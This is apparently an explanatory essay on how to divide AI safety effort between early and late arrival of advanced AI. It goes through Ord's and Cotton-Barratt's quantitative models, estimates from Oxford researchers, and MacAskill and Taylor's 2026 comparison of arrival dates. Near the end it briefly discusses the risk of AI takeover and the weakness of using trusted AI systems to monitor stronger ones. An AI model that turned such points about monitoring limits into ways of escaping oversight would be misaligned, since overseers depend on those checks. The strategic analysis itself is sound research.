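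A second commenter asked whether 25 to 35 years was really a long time, and raised an objection unrelated to recruiting. If AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, and most safety research will happen after the next 20, people who start now will do a much larger share of the total work in the 10-year case. Their work adds little if AI comes late, since later researchers would have done the easiest work anyway, but it adds a lot if AI comes before those researchers arrive.

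Ord accepted this argument when Owen Cotton-Barratt, also at Oxford, put a version of it to him. In a note added to the essay on the institute's website, Ord called it a major additional reason for early direct work, which hedges against the risk coming sooner than expected, and said the effect can be large. He did not revise his rough estimates or say how much the share of early research should rise. With that note, "less than a tenth" applies only to early research on a danger that is certain to be far away.

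### The return to the essay in 2026

In January 2026, Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for the forum, brought the essay back and asked whether the movement had divided its effort well in the years since. He wondered whether people should have focused more on building money, power, general expertise and a larger, more cohesive community. He also ran a poll on whether the movement should have invested more in community growth over the past decade, at the expense of research.

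Only a few people commented under Ord's essay, and they were discussing effective altruism as a whole, so their answers are weak evidence about AI safety. One found it hard to question what had been a marked success, but thought the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand, and that people had several times diverted energy and resources from things that were producing good growth. Another admired the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones, and thought effective altruists could have invested in growth in the same way. Clara Torres Latorre's judgment of the past decade, like Ord's plans for it, depended on when she expected advanced AI to arrive. She said her answer rested largely on her view that people with short timelines had more influence on the discussion than their dates justified.

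Two months later, in his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord put his median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years away. He still thought that building organisations and fields could have enormous effects. In 2009 he and William MacAskill had launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people had since joined. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before the essay, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. By 2026 it had hundreds of practitioners. These are real cases of compounding, but Ord chose them because they worked, and a fair average would include movements that failed to attract members.

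The 2026 essay treats direct work differently from the 2014 one. Ord wrote that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which multiplies the value of direct work done now. In some cases he thought this mattered more than the chance that a long project would finish too late. He still guessed that people working on AI were doing too little work that takes five or more years to produce results. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord estimated that the chance of AI coming too soon might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half. A project that would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as a quick one would still do much more good after that loss. He wanted different people to prepare for different dates, so that no one had to hedge against all of them.

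Ord had also become more cautious about how much weight to give nearsightedness. *Which questions can't we punt* makes a modern version of the argument for waiting. It recommends that researchers postpone many questions about the later stages of AI development, such as how to govern space or make deals with advanced AI agents. Its case depends on AI systems doing much of the research later. In reply, Ord supposed a 50% chance that more than a hundred times as much work would go into a topic before anyone needed the answer, and a 50% chance of little or no extra work. Early research on the topic would then lose about half its value. Since one topic is often more than twice as good as another, he called this a factor in choosing what to work on but not a filter.

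By the same calculation, early research loses nine-tenths of its value only if there is a 90% chance that later work will replace it, and Ord thought it hard to be that confident about most topics. His 2014 estimate of one-tenth also had other reasons behind it, such as the chance of working on the wrong risk. But one reason he gave was that others might do the work anyway, and by his later reasoning that alone would rarely justify so steep a discount.

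## The argument that early-arrival work counts for more

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, contains a much fuller version of the argument that Ord accepted from Owen Cotton-Barratt. In it, Cotton-Barratt argued that people who worry about AI may be doing too little to prepare for its early arrival, even though early arrival is the less likely case.

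Cotton-Barratt started from three premises: nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, extra work on a problem has diminishing returns, and far more safety work will have been done if AI arrives late than if it arrives early. One year of research adds 1% to a total of 100 years but only 0.01% to a total of 10,000, so it is likely to change more if AI arrives early. This is a reason to do direct work early, and to prefer working on risks that might come early over risks that cannot. He also gave a simpler reason for doing direct work soon, which is that some unforeseen event may ruin long preparations before they produce results.

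### "Soon" and "later"

Cotton-Barratt compared two cases. AI comes "soon" if it arrives within 20 years and "later" if it arrives in the 50 years after that. He left out the possibility that it takes more than 70 years or never comes, because work done in 2015 would probably matter less in those cases. He chose 20 years as a rough guess at where the best strategies diverge, and readers who prefer another cut-off can use it without changing the method.

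Preparing for advanced AI to arrive soon mostly means direct work, such as work on the value-loading problem, the problem of giving a machine goals that match human values. Researchers might also guess what kind of AI people will build and try to make that kind safe, instead of looking for a solution that covers every kind. Preparing for a later arrival leaves time for field-building, such as persuading people to take up careers in AI safety, which could take decades to produce results.

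When Cotton-Barratt announced the report, a reader asked what work to prepare for AI's early arrival would look like and whether MIRI's research counted. He replied in the comments on *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time* that he had avoided taking a position because the analysis did not depend on one. He suggested studying the designs most likely to lead to AI, working out how to contain such a system, and collecting good data on human values in case machines can learn them easily. He accepted that all of these might prove useless. He added that some work in cybersecurity might also help.

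### Why an extra year of work is worth 1/x

The models depend on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt had worked on this in an earlier essay about problems whose difficulty nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is hard, but a planner could estimate the cost fairly well. Nobody can do the same for building an economical fusion reactor or writing down exactly what humans value.

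He treated such a problem as one that people solve only when their total work reaches some unknown threshold. Because they don't know the threshold, they have to spread their beliefs about it over a wide range. As a rough test, he suggested that a problem counts as one of unknown difficulty if nobody would put more than a 30% chance on the threshold falling within any single tenfold range.

As an invented example, suppose that making AI safe takes between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, where a researcher-year is one person's full-time work for a year. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges in that span, going from 10 researcher-years to 100 raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by another 25 points but takes ten times as much work.

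The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of the total work. If the threshold lies between a and b, and people have done x units of work, then

chance of success = log(x/a) / log(b/a)

chance added by one more unit = 1 / (x × log(b/a))

with natural logarithms. In the example log(b/a) is about 9.2, so an extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points when the total is 100 and 0.011 when it is 1,000. For a given problem, the value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/x.

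Cotton-Barratt also started from a Pareto distribution, a standard way to represent complete ignorance about scale, and got the same 1/x result.

### The direct-work model

In the simpler of his two models, work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. S stands for the safety problem if AI comes soon and L for the problem if it comes later. The value v of an extra unit of work on either problem is the probability p that people will face it, times the probability m that the extra unit solves it:

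v(S) = p(S) × m(S) and v(L) = p(L) × m(L)

The total work a problem receives before people need the solution is r. Cotton-Barratt weighted this total by relevance, so that a year spent on a dead end counts for less than a year spent on the right question. He wrote n for the relevance of a unit of work done today, compared with one done when AI has nearly arrived, which is how he allowed for nearsightedness. From the 1/x rule, m is proportional to n/r, and dividing one value by the other gives

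v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The last fraction is inverted because a larger total makes extra work less valuable. A result above 1 favours work aimed at early arrival. Cotton-Barratt left out some terms that he expected to be close to equal for the two problems, such as the range of each problem's possible difficulty.

The invented figures below show how the formula works. The probabilities add up to one because the example ignores arrival after 70 years. The last row belongs to the other model.

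| Symbol | Meaning | Soon | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | chance that AI arrives in this window | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| n | relevance of a researcher-year done today | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| r | total researcher-years before AI arrives | 300 | 3,000 |
| h | researcher-years done so far | 20 | 60 |

For "soon", p × n/r is 0.18 × 0.6/300, or 0.00036. For "later", it is 0.82 × 0.4/3,000, or about 0.00011. Dividing both by 9.2 turns them into probabilities, so a researcher-year aimed at early arrival has about a 1 in 26,000 chance of making the difference, and one aimed at later arrival about 1 in 84,000. Later arrival is more than four times as likely, but an extra researcher-year is worth 3.3 times as much if spent on early arrival.

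Cotton-Barratt noted that because the total, r, is unknown, the right quantity is the average of 1/r, not 1 divided by the average of r. Suppose the early case will receive either 100 or 500 researcher-years, with equal probability. The average total is 300, and 1/300 is about 0.0033. But the average of 1/100 and 1/500 is 0.006, nearly twice as much, because extra work is especially valuable if few other people contribute.

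### The growth model

Cotton-Barratt thought the assumption that today's work has no effect on later work was particularly questionable. His other model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that the total work on each problem grows exponentially because of the attention and work the problem has already received. If someone raises the total so far by 1%, the total will still be 1% higher in 10 or 40 years.

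If people have done h units of work so far and the total grows at a rate g, it will be h × e^(gt) after t years. The chance of success depends on the logarithm of this total, which is log(h) + gt. One more unit today raises log(h) by about 1/h, whatever t is, so the arrival date drops out of the calculation. Nearsightedness drops out too, since the extra unit matters as a share of the base from which the field grows. That leaves

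v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Suppose that, in the invented example, work on both problems doubles every four years. If AI comes in 16 years, the 20 researcher-years on early arrival will have grown to 320, and one extra researcher-year today will have become 16. If AI comes in 24 years, the 60 researcher-years on later arrival will have grown to 3,840, and one extra researcher-year will have become 64. The later case gets four times as many extra researcher-years, but they make up a smaller share of the total, 1.7% against 5%. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.18 × 5% for "soon" and 0.82 × 1.7% for "later", a ratio of about 0.66, so this time "later" scores higher.

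### The estimates from Oxford

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the four ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities after discussing it. He collected five estimates for each of the other ratios, made without discussion.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L): how likely "soon" is compared with "later" | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
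| n(S)/n(L): relevance of today's work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S): total work each problem will receive | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S): work done so far | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so extra work aimed at early arrival is worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at later arrival. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so the later-arrival work is worth about 1.5 times as much. The invented figures in the previous table match these medians.

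The estimates behind the medians differ a great deal. The next table shows how each result changes when one ratio moves from its lowest estimate to its highest and the others stay at their medians.

| Ratio that changes | Direct-work model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| p(S)/p(L) | 2.6 to 26 | 0.51 to 5.1 |
| n(S)/n(L) | 1.1 to 6.6 | no effect |
| r(L)/r(S) | 0.46 to 9.9 | no effect |
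| h(L)/h(S) | no effect | 0.22 to 2.2 |
| all of them | 0.12 to 153 | 0.17 to 17 |

The direct-work model's results range from later work being eight times as valuable, with every ratio at its lowest, to early work being 153 times as valuable, with every ratio at its highest. Few people would hold all the extreme views at once, so the middle rows better show how much a reasonable person's answer might vary. With the probabilities at their median, 19 of the 25 combinations of the five estimates of n(S)/n(L) and the five of r(L)/r(S) favour early arrival. In the growth model, only two of the five estimates of h(L)/h(S) do.

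Five or eight people from one institute are a very small sample, and their figures are not independent. They worked together, talked about these questions and probably shared many assumptions, and the eight had discussed the probabilities before answering. Cotton-Barratt remarked that most of these quantities had received little previous attention, and that switching from one person's figures to another's might reverse a definite preference.

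Of these estimates, only the ratio of probabilities can be checked against other evidence from the period. Its median of 0.22 implies about an 18% chance of "soon", if AI comes within 70 years. Interpolating linearly between the 10% and 50% dates that the most-cited authors gave Müller and Bostrom gives about a 27% chance of arrival by 2035, and a ratio of about 0.4. That ratio raises the direct-work result to 6 and the growth result to 1.2, so both models favour work on early arrival.

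Forecasts at the institute itself were even earlier by 2017, when the median answer in Ord's exercise with its staff was 2034. That puts at least half of the probability in the first 20 years. If early and late arrival are equally likely, a ratio of 1, the result is 15 in the direct-work model and 3 in the growth model. The people may not have been the same as in 2015, and the other ratios would have changed as the field grew. But the case for focusing on later arrival in the growth model depended on people thinking early arrival was fairly unlikely, and by 2017 some well-placed people no longer thought so.

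### Somewhere in between

Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to include parts of both. But the effect through growth is much larger than the direct effect, so the answer need not be near the middle of 3.3 and 0.66, which would be a mild preference for "soon". In the invented example, if AI arrives early, one researcher-year contributes 0.6/300, or 0.2% of the total, directly and 5% through growth. If it arrives later, the figures are about 0.013% and 1.7%, so growth matters 125 times as much as the direct contribution.

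Even a weak growth effect therefore dominates the result. If today's work attracts only a hundredth as much later work as the growth model assumes, the combined ratio is about 1.8. At a tenth it is about 0.85, and it breaks even at around a twentieth. The exact figures depend on the invented totals, but someone who believes that research attracts new researchers to any significant extent should be closer to the growth model than to the direct-work model.

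This supports another of Cotton-Barratt's conclusions, that work on scenarios where AI arrives late is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work, and that people doing it should try to maximise this effect. An obscure technical paper about AI arriving in 2060 would achieve very little in either model.

### How much more work later arrival will receive

The direct-work result depends most on the estimate that late-arrival scenarios will receive ten times as much work as early-arrival ones. The advantage of early-arrival work disappears if the true figure is about three times. The estimate seems reasonable if effort builds up steadily, because people will put more effort into a problem if they have decades longer to work on it and live in a richer world.

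But attention may depend more on how close AI looks than on the date. If funders and researchers rush in during the last decade before AI arrives, they will do so whether it arrives early or late. Suppose the rush adds 6,000 researcher-years in each case to the 300 and 3,000 in the invented example. The totals are then 6,300 and 9,000, a ratio of 1.4, which is also the lowest estimate that Cotton-Barratt received. The direct-work model then gives just under 0.5 and favours later arrival.

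The surge in recruits after 2020 gives this objection some support, since the field probably added more researcher-years in 2025 alone than it had accumulated by 2015. If advanced AI arrives by 2035, that will count as "soon" in the report's terms, but a large field will have had several years to work on safety.

The direct-work model's other assumption is that today's work does not change what others do, but it can reduce their work as well as increase it. In a companion essay on the value of research, Cotton-Barratt suggested that extra work probably leaves other people's effort unchanged in the very short term, may attract more in the medium term, and may displace some in the long term, as other funders see that the best opportunities have gone. Displacement weakens the case for direct work on later arrival, because there is more time for it to happen. If half of an extra year's work on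 later arrival replaces work that someone else would have done, the direct-work result doubles to 6.6.

### Whether returns are logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt warned that his models depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that the usual way of comparing problems, by scale, neglectedness and solvability, applies whatever the shape of the returns. The total effect is logarithmic only if scale and solvability stay constant as people put in more work.

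His essay on unknown difficulty described cases in which the rule does not hold. A problem may require a large amount of routine work, or a slow method may be certain to solve it eventually. Either condition could determine whether extra work is more valuable for early or later arrival. If making AI safe takes at least 1,000 researcher-years and the early case will receive only 300, a little extra work on early arrival achieves nothing. If 2,000 researcher-years are certain to be enough and the later case will receive 3,000, extra work on later arrival also achieves nothing, because others will solve the problem anyway.

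In another essay, Cotton-Barratt used a separate argument to show that returns across a whole field of many different problems should be roughly logarithmic if the problems range widely in difficulty, the harder ones are not systematically more valuable, and no single discovery is worth far more than the others. He cautioned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. AI safety was near its beginning in 2015, and one great insight might be worth more than all the rest.

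A small simulation in that essay shows how much the shape of the returns matters. It has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and people work on all the unsolved ones at once. When the total work doubles from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of 1.4. Under the logarithmic rule, it would fall by a factor of 2. If returns fell as slowly as in the simulation throughout, ten times as much work would cut the value of an extra unit by a factor of about 3, and the direct-work result would drop from 3.3 to 1.0.

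Cotton-Barratt doubted that this case was realistic. Returns fall slowly in it because, as problems run out, people concentrate on the few that remain, whereas a real field usually finds new questions. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9, very close to the rule.

### Whether the two problems are separate

The models assume that work on early arrival and work on later arrival don't help each other. Cotton-Barratt thought this unrealistic but didn't know which way it biased the answer. A commenter on his announcement suggested that funding research for early arrival could also create better conditions for research on later arrival. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on which arrival dates offer the most influence, makes the similar point that direct work aimed at early arrival builds a research community that can turn to other problems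 if AI takes longer.

In the growth model, a year of work on early arrival is worth 0.66 of a year on later arrival. If about a third of the benefit of early-arrival work carries over to the later problem, the two kinds of work are equally valuable. But work on later arrival may help with the early case too. If half the benefit carries over in each direction, the value of early-arrival work relative to later-arrival work rises from 0.66 to 0.87 in the growth model and falls from 3.3 to 1.4 in the direct-work model. Equal overlap in both directions moves both results towards 1, so the choice of model matters less.

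Work aimed at early arrival is probably more useful if AI arrives late than work aimed at late arrival is if AI arrives early. Later researchers can use earlier findings that still apply, and the people who did the research may still be working. A programme that interests schoolchildren in AI safety will hardly help if AI arrives in eight years. This favours early-arrival work somewhat, though recruiting a capable adult could help within a few years.

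Overlap also affects the estimates. Someone who counted MIRI's mathematical research only as work on later arrival would get a much higher h(L)/h(S) than someone who counted it towards both. Cotton-Barratt was reluctant to define the two kinds of work, so it is hard to know whether the five people were estimating the same thing.

### Whether growth goes on until AI arrives

The growth model's least realistic assumption is that the field grows exponentially forever, which Cotton-Barratt acknowledged favours later arrival. Fields usually level off. If AI safety reaches its full size in 2040, it will probably do so with or without any one recruit from 2015. That recruit's effect on the total then fades over the following decades, but it is still strong if AI arrives while the field is growing. If growth does level off, the model's figure of 0.66 is too low.

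The Oxford estimates also fit poorly with endless growth. Suppose AI arrives after either 10 or 45 years, the midpoints of the two windows. If later arrival starts with three times as much work as early arrival and ends with ten times as much, the total grows only 3.3-fold over those 35 years, or about 3.5% a year. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at between 10% and 25% a year. Even 10% a year would multiply the total by 28 over 35 years, leaving later arrival with 84 times as much work as early arrival.

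The researchers may have expected growth to slow down, or they may have guessed too low. If they guessed too low and the extra growth comes from today's work, the growth model applies and its result does not change. If the extra growth comes from outside, for instance public alarm at what AI can do, the direct-work model applies. With a ratio of 84, that model gives about 28 in favour of early arrival.

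Early growth was faster than any of these rates. According to AI Impacts, more than 50 organisations had programmes explicitly about AI safety in 2016, and the field spent more that year than in 2014 and 2015 combined. When a field grows this quickly, an extra year of work becomes a much smaller share of the total within a few years. Under the growth model, that is a reason to do both kinds of work sooner.

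### A portfolio with a slight tilt

Cotton-Barratt hesitated to take the models' outputs at face value, but he thought they gave solid reason to believe that neither work on early arrival nor work on later arrival was better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity in one would therefore often beat a typical opportunity in the other. He also thought the models weakly suggested putting more effort into early arrival, and he leaned the same way after considering, without a model, whether people tend to avoid work that will probably look wasted.

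He suggested a portfolio of separate efforts aimed at different dates, rather than having everyone work on early arrival, since a single strategy meant to suit all dates might suit none. In the direct-work model, the tilt toward early arrival should be limited because r(S) rises as more people prepare for it, and each extra year of work is worth less. At the median estimates, the two kinds of work are equally valuable when early arrival receives a third as much work in total as later arrival. In the invented example, the early case should get about 1,000 researcher-years instead of 300, and extra effort beyond that should go to later arrival.

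In a talk two years later, Cotton-Barratt (2017) replaced the two windows with four and matched each to a kind of work:

- **Within 10 years:** there is no time for a degree followed by a doctorate. People who already have relevant skills or contacts may have a great deal of influence, and many others may have no useful way to help.
- **10 to 25 years:** people can build careers, networks, institutions and academic fields.
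- **25 to 60 years:** many of the leading researchers will have retired and methods may have changed several times, so it matters more to lay good foundations than to be quick.
- **More than 60 years:** something else may have transformed society first. The best preparation is to build broad institutions that help people of that time think clearly and act well.

He rejected doing only work that would be fairly useful whatever the date, because it might miss the best opportunities, some of which people notice only when they picture a specific situation. Planning for the most likely date ignores leverage, which he defined roughly as how much a year of someone's best effort would change the outcome in a given scenario. Leverage is close to m in the 2015 models, except that it varies from person to person.

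Multiplying likelihood by leverage, as those models do, is better, but he warned against doing it naively. Leverage falls as other people take the good opportunities, and one person may have strong opportunities for several arrival dates. He wanted the community to discuss the probabilities, the leverage and the diminishing returns together and agree on an ideal portfolio. Each person could then ask where the community fell short of it and what they were comparatively good at.

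He illustrated comparative advantage with Harry, Ron and Hermione, who must each take one of three tasks. Hermione is the best at all three but can't do them all, so the question is which assignment gets all three done well. The same reasoning applies across generations. If advanced AI is far off, people in the future will see its concrete problems more clearly, while people in 2017 were better placed to start institutions whose benefits compound over time. He thought most projects should have one main scenario in mind and avoid doing harm in the others. Ord gave much the same advice in the 2026 interview with Wiblin, although he accepted that work on early arrival was more concrete and more neglected.

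### What became of the models

Cotton-Barratt thought better estimates of the ratios could have strategic value. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, the Future of Life Institute recommended a $119,670 grant for him to build a fuller model. The plan was to measure nearsightedness by examining how well people in the past had predicted which measures would help with a coming challenge. After a workshop in June 2016, he concluded that the model also needed to separate scenarios in which a single group with advanced AI gains a decisive advantage over everyone else from scenarios in which no group does. His colleague Max Dalton modelled how money and people produce progress on a safety problem, and found technical research easier to represent than strategy or ethics.

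Later modellers also studied when funders should spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool that calculates a spending schedule. They tentatively advised funders to spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%, at a time when the community was spending at most 3%. In most cases the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest, which suggests that a funder can get the timing somewhat wrong without losing most of the value.

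Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report remained the usual reference on how to balance work on different time horizons. The EA Forum's topic page *Timing of existential risk mitigation* cites it for basic quantitative models. In a 2019 exchange on LessWrong, one participant said that someone who thinks both an urgent and a distant concern are possible should put almost all their effort into the urgent one. Another did not find this obvious and asked for the argument. A third called the report the standard source and quoted its passages on diminishing returns and nearsightedness, but said the quotation was slightly unrepresentative because the report was largely undecided and recommended a portfolio.

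The participant who had made the original remark explained that a task is urgent when there is little time to spare after allowing for how long it takes. If coffee takes 10 minutes to make and is due in 15, there are five minutes to spare. If bread is due in an hour but the oven has to start heating immediately, the oven is more urgent, although the bread is due later. By this definition, training researchers for an AI that is 30 years away could be more urgent than a short project for one that is 10 years away. The remark therefore does not always favour work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt's models cannot be used to work out when it does, because they have no term for how long work takes.

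## What the early-arrival argument leaves out

Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model compared arrival dates by how likely they were, how relevant today's research would be and how much work other people would do. Extra work is worth most where the total is smallest, so taken to its limit, the model implies that the best of several equally likely dates to prepare for is next month, even though nobody could finish anything useful by then. He also assumed that a good outcome is worth the same whenever AI arrives, and his models leave out the damage that warnings of early arrival might do if AI comes late.

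### When there is too little time

Safety research helps only if somebody finishes it and the people building advanced AI hear about it and adopt it. If the research takes two years and adoption takes another, it achieves nothing when AI arrives within three years, even if nobody else is working on the possibility of such an early arrival. Other work, such as writing a book, takes longer. Ord allowed about five years for planning a book, finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for it to come out, and then a year or more for it to influence readers.

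The objection that work can't help if AI arrives within a few years only slightly changes Cotton-Barratt's result, because he defined "soon" as any time in the following 20 years. The Oxford estimates imply about an 18% chance of arrival in that period. If that chance is spread evenly over the 20 years and work can't help with an arrival in the first three, there is about a 15% chance of an early arrival that the work could affect. Work on early arrival is then worth 2.8 times as much as work on later arrival, instead of 3.3 times.

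The objection is much stronger for someone who expects advanced AI within a year or two. In 2026 Ord told Wiblin that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought a later date more likely. Nine months could be enough time for an adviser inside an AI company to change a decision about a particular system, but not for a student to finish a degree. Money would not help much either. According to Forethought's research note on leverage, projects need time to grow and new researchers need training, so even a well-funded field would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by the end of 2027.

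Unfinished research may still be useful. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand a half-developed research agenda to AI systems that are able to continue it. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment of what to study. One critic guessed that early arrival would still make such research about ten times less useful, because deep theory takes time away from work on the systems that companies are about to release. The handover also requires a period in which AI can do good research and people can still control it. If that period lasts weeks, a half-developed agenda will help very little.

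The arrival of advanced AI may also be too strict a deadline for safety work. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a newsletter article from June 2026, considers when the decisions that shape the outcome will be made, which may be some years after transformative AI first appears. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed rough figures that place 15% of the importance of these decisions before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. On these figures, work finished a year or two after arrival could still matter.

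### What late arrival gives people time to build

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without people: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A later date gives people more time to recruit, invest and learn. If the effective altruism community kept growing at its past rate of 10% to 25% a year, its resources would be 2 to 6 times larger in 2035 than in 2027, and 6 to 56 times larger in 2045.

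How much this helps a particular funder depends on how fast everyone else grows. If returns are logarithmic, the effect of a funder's money depends on its share of the total. Suppose a foundation has 1% of the field's money in 2027 and earns 5% a year after inflation, while the field's funding grows by 25% a year. By 2035 its share will be about 0.25%, so its money will achieve about a quarter as much as it would have in 2027. If the foundation instead spends the money on recruiting, and the value of that recruiting grows as fast as the field's funding, its share stays at 1% and crowding gives it no reason to prefer early arrival.

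Money may also buy more if AI comes late. MacAskill and Taylor expected progress after the automation of AI research to be slower in that case, because a later surge would depend more on building chips. Software that improves software is the fastest feedback loop and probably the first that AI will automate. Slower progress would leave a longer period in which people control AI systems about as capable as human researchers. A funder could then pay for as many of these systems as its budget allowed, without having to find and train anyone.

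People would also understand the problem better. MacAskill and Taylor pointed out that it was only in the last few years that researchers had publicly analysed some threats in depth, such as a small group using AI to stage a coup. But some of what people know in 2026 will no longer apply. Ord noted that nine years earlier the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist. By 2035 a financial crash might have removed the leading AI companies, and American limits on chip exports might have given China 13 years of practice at making its own chips. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies, and MacAskill and Taylor expected them to have less influence if a government took over AI development or development moved to China.

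In 2017, CLR, a group that studies how to prevent large-scale suffering, published Tobias Baumann's *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, in which he considered late as well as early arrival. He agreed that safety work would be more neglected, and so more valuable, if AI came unexpectedly soon. If it came late and gradually, failures would become costly as more industries used AI, so customers and regulators would force companies to make it safe. The effort might grow as large as the one on climate change. Baumann leaned towards the late, gradual scenario and was mildly sceptical that technical work was the best choice. He made an exception for work on the problem of safety methods that stop working once AI becomes capable enough. This exception is large because companies have little commercial reason to fix a fault that has not yet appeared in any product.

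### The odds of success

Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, the value of an extra unit of work depends on the total but not on how hopeful the situation already is. A different assumption brings in the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose that each doubling of the work multiplies these odds by a fixed amount. If q is the existing chance of success and x is the total work, then

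chance added by one more unit is proportional to q × (1 − q) / x

Crowding still matters, since x is in the denominator. But q × (1 − q) is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50% and only about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. For the same total amount of work, an extra year therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much in the first case as in the other two.

Two people who agree about arrival dates and neglectedness could still make opposite choices if they disagree about the chances of a good outcome. Someone who thinks that AI will probably go well, and that most of the danger lies in an unexpectedly early arrival, should focus on that case, while someone who thinks early arrival is almost certain to end badly should focus on later dates, where success is possible.

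MacAskill and Taylor thought that AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, was less likely if AI came late. More people would have worked on preventing it, and slower progress would give them more warning. Many plans also rely on weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, which works badly if capabilities jump. But a later kind of AI could be harder to make safe. Today's systems first learn from human writing, which gives them a good understanding of human values, while a later kind might learn from scratch by winning strategy games.

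An expected arrival date does not by itself determine how likely a catastrophe is. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026) points out that even skeptics of existential risk from AI now often expect human-level AI within ten years. They still disagree greatly about the danger with people who are more worried, probably because they expect the later stages of AI development to take much longer.

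### What success is worth

MacAskill and Taylor separated two ways of improving the long-term future, each of which depends on the other:

takeover impact = (cut in the chance of AI takeover) × (value of the future if there is no takeover)

trajectory impact = (increase in the value of the future if there is no takeover) × (chance of no takeover)

In an invented example, a future after AI takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. The chance of avoiding takeover is 60%, and the future is worth 0.20 if takeover is avoided. A project that raises that chance by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.002, in expected value. A project that instead raises the value from 0.20 to 0.21 adds 0.01 × 0.60, or 0.006.

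To compare the value of a saved future at the three dates, they assumed that nearly all of that value comes from futures close to the best possible. They then estimated the chance of meeting each of four conditions for such a future, given that people have avoided takeover and met the conditions above it in the table.

| Condition | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
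| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and cooperate | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
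| All four together | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

The last row multiplies the four chances. For Taylor's 2045 case, Forethought gives 0.14, slightly lower than the product. MacAskill's 2035 figure is about a quarter of Taylor's, mostly because he had a much stricter view of what counts as good values. That difference cancels out when comparing dates. Both estimated that the future would be most valuable if automated AI research arrives in 2035, about 30% to 50% more valuable than if it arrives in 2027 and at least 60% more than if it arrives in 2045.

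The main worry about 2027 was that fast progress would let a few people seize power, while for 2045 it was China. Taylor put the chance that China gains a decisive lead at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates, and both authors thought extreme concentration of power was about 50% likely under Chinese dominance. They had expected later dates to look better. They also said a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the earliest date first.

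Given the 30% to 50% advantage, a person who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 should prefer to prepare for arrival in 2027 only if they could cut the risk by more than about 1.5 points in that case. MacAskill and Taylor thought experienced researchers and policymakers who could start immediately might well meet this condition. They concluded that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if AI is 2 to 10 years away.

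| Goal and resource | Arrival date with most leverage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent takeover, by direct work | Nearer 2 years than 10 | Few others are ready, and experienced people can act at once |
| Prevent takeover, by funding | Nearer 10 years | New projects have time to absorb the money, and AI researchers may be for hire |
| Improve the future if there is no takeover | More than 10 years | The future is more likely to escape takeover, so improvements are more likely to count |

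They were least sure of the last row, because they could not tell whether the future would be easier or harder to improve if AI came late. They also left out how likely each date is, so the table shows only half of the calculation. Some of their examples follow from the table's logic. Outreach to school and university students, support for candidates in state elections and help for AI safety research in China all bring benefits late, while detailed plans that use existing techniques bring them early.

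A planner in 2015 could not have copied this table, since it depends on the wealth, companies and politics of 2026, but its structure applies to any year. The difference in the value of a saved future is small compared with the possible difference in crowding. If ten times as much work will go toward late arrival as toward early arrival, as Cotton-Barratt's colleagues guessed, a 1.5-fold difference in value would matter only in close decisions.

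### Looking silly and crying wolf

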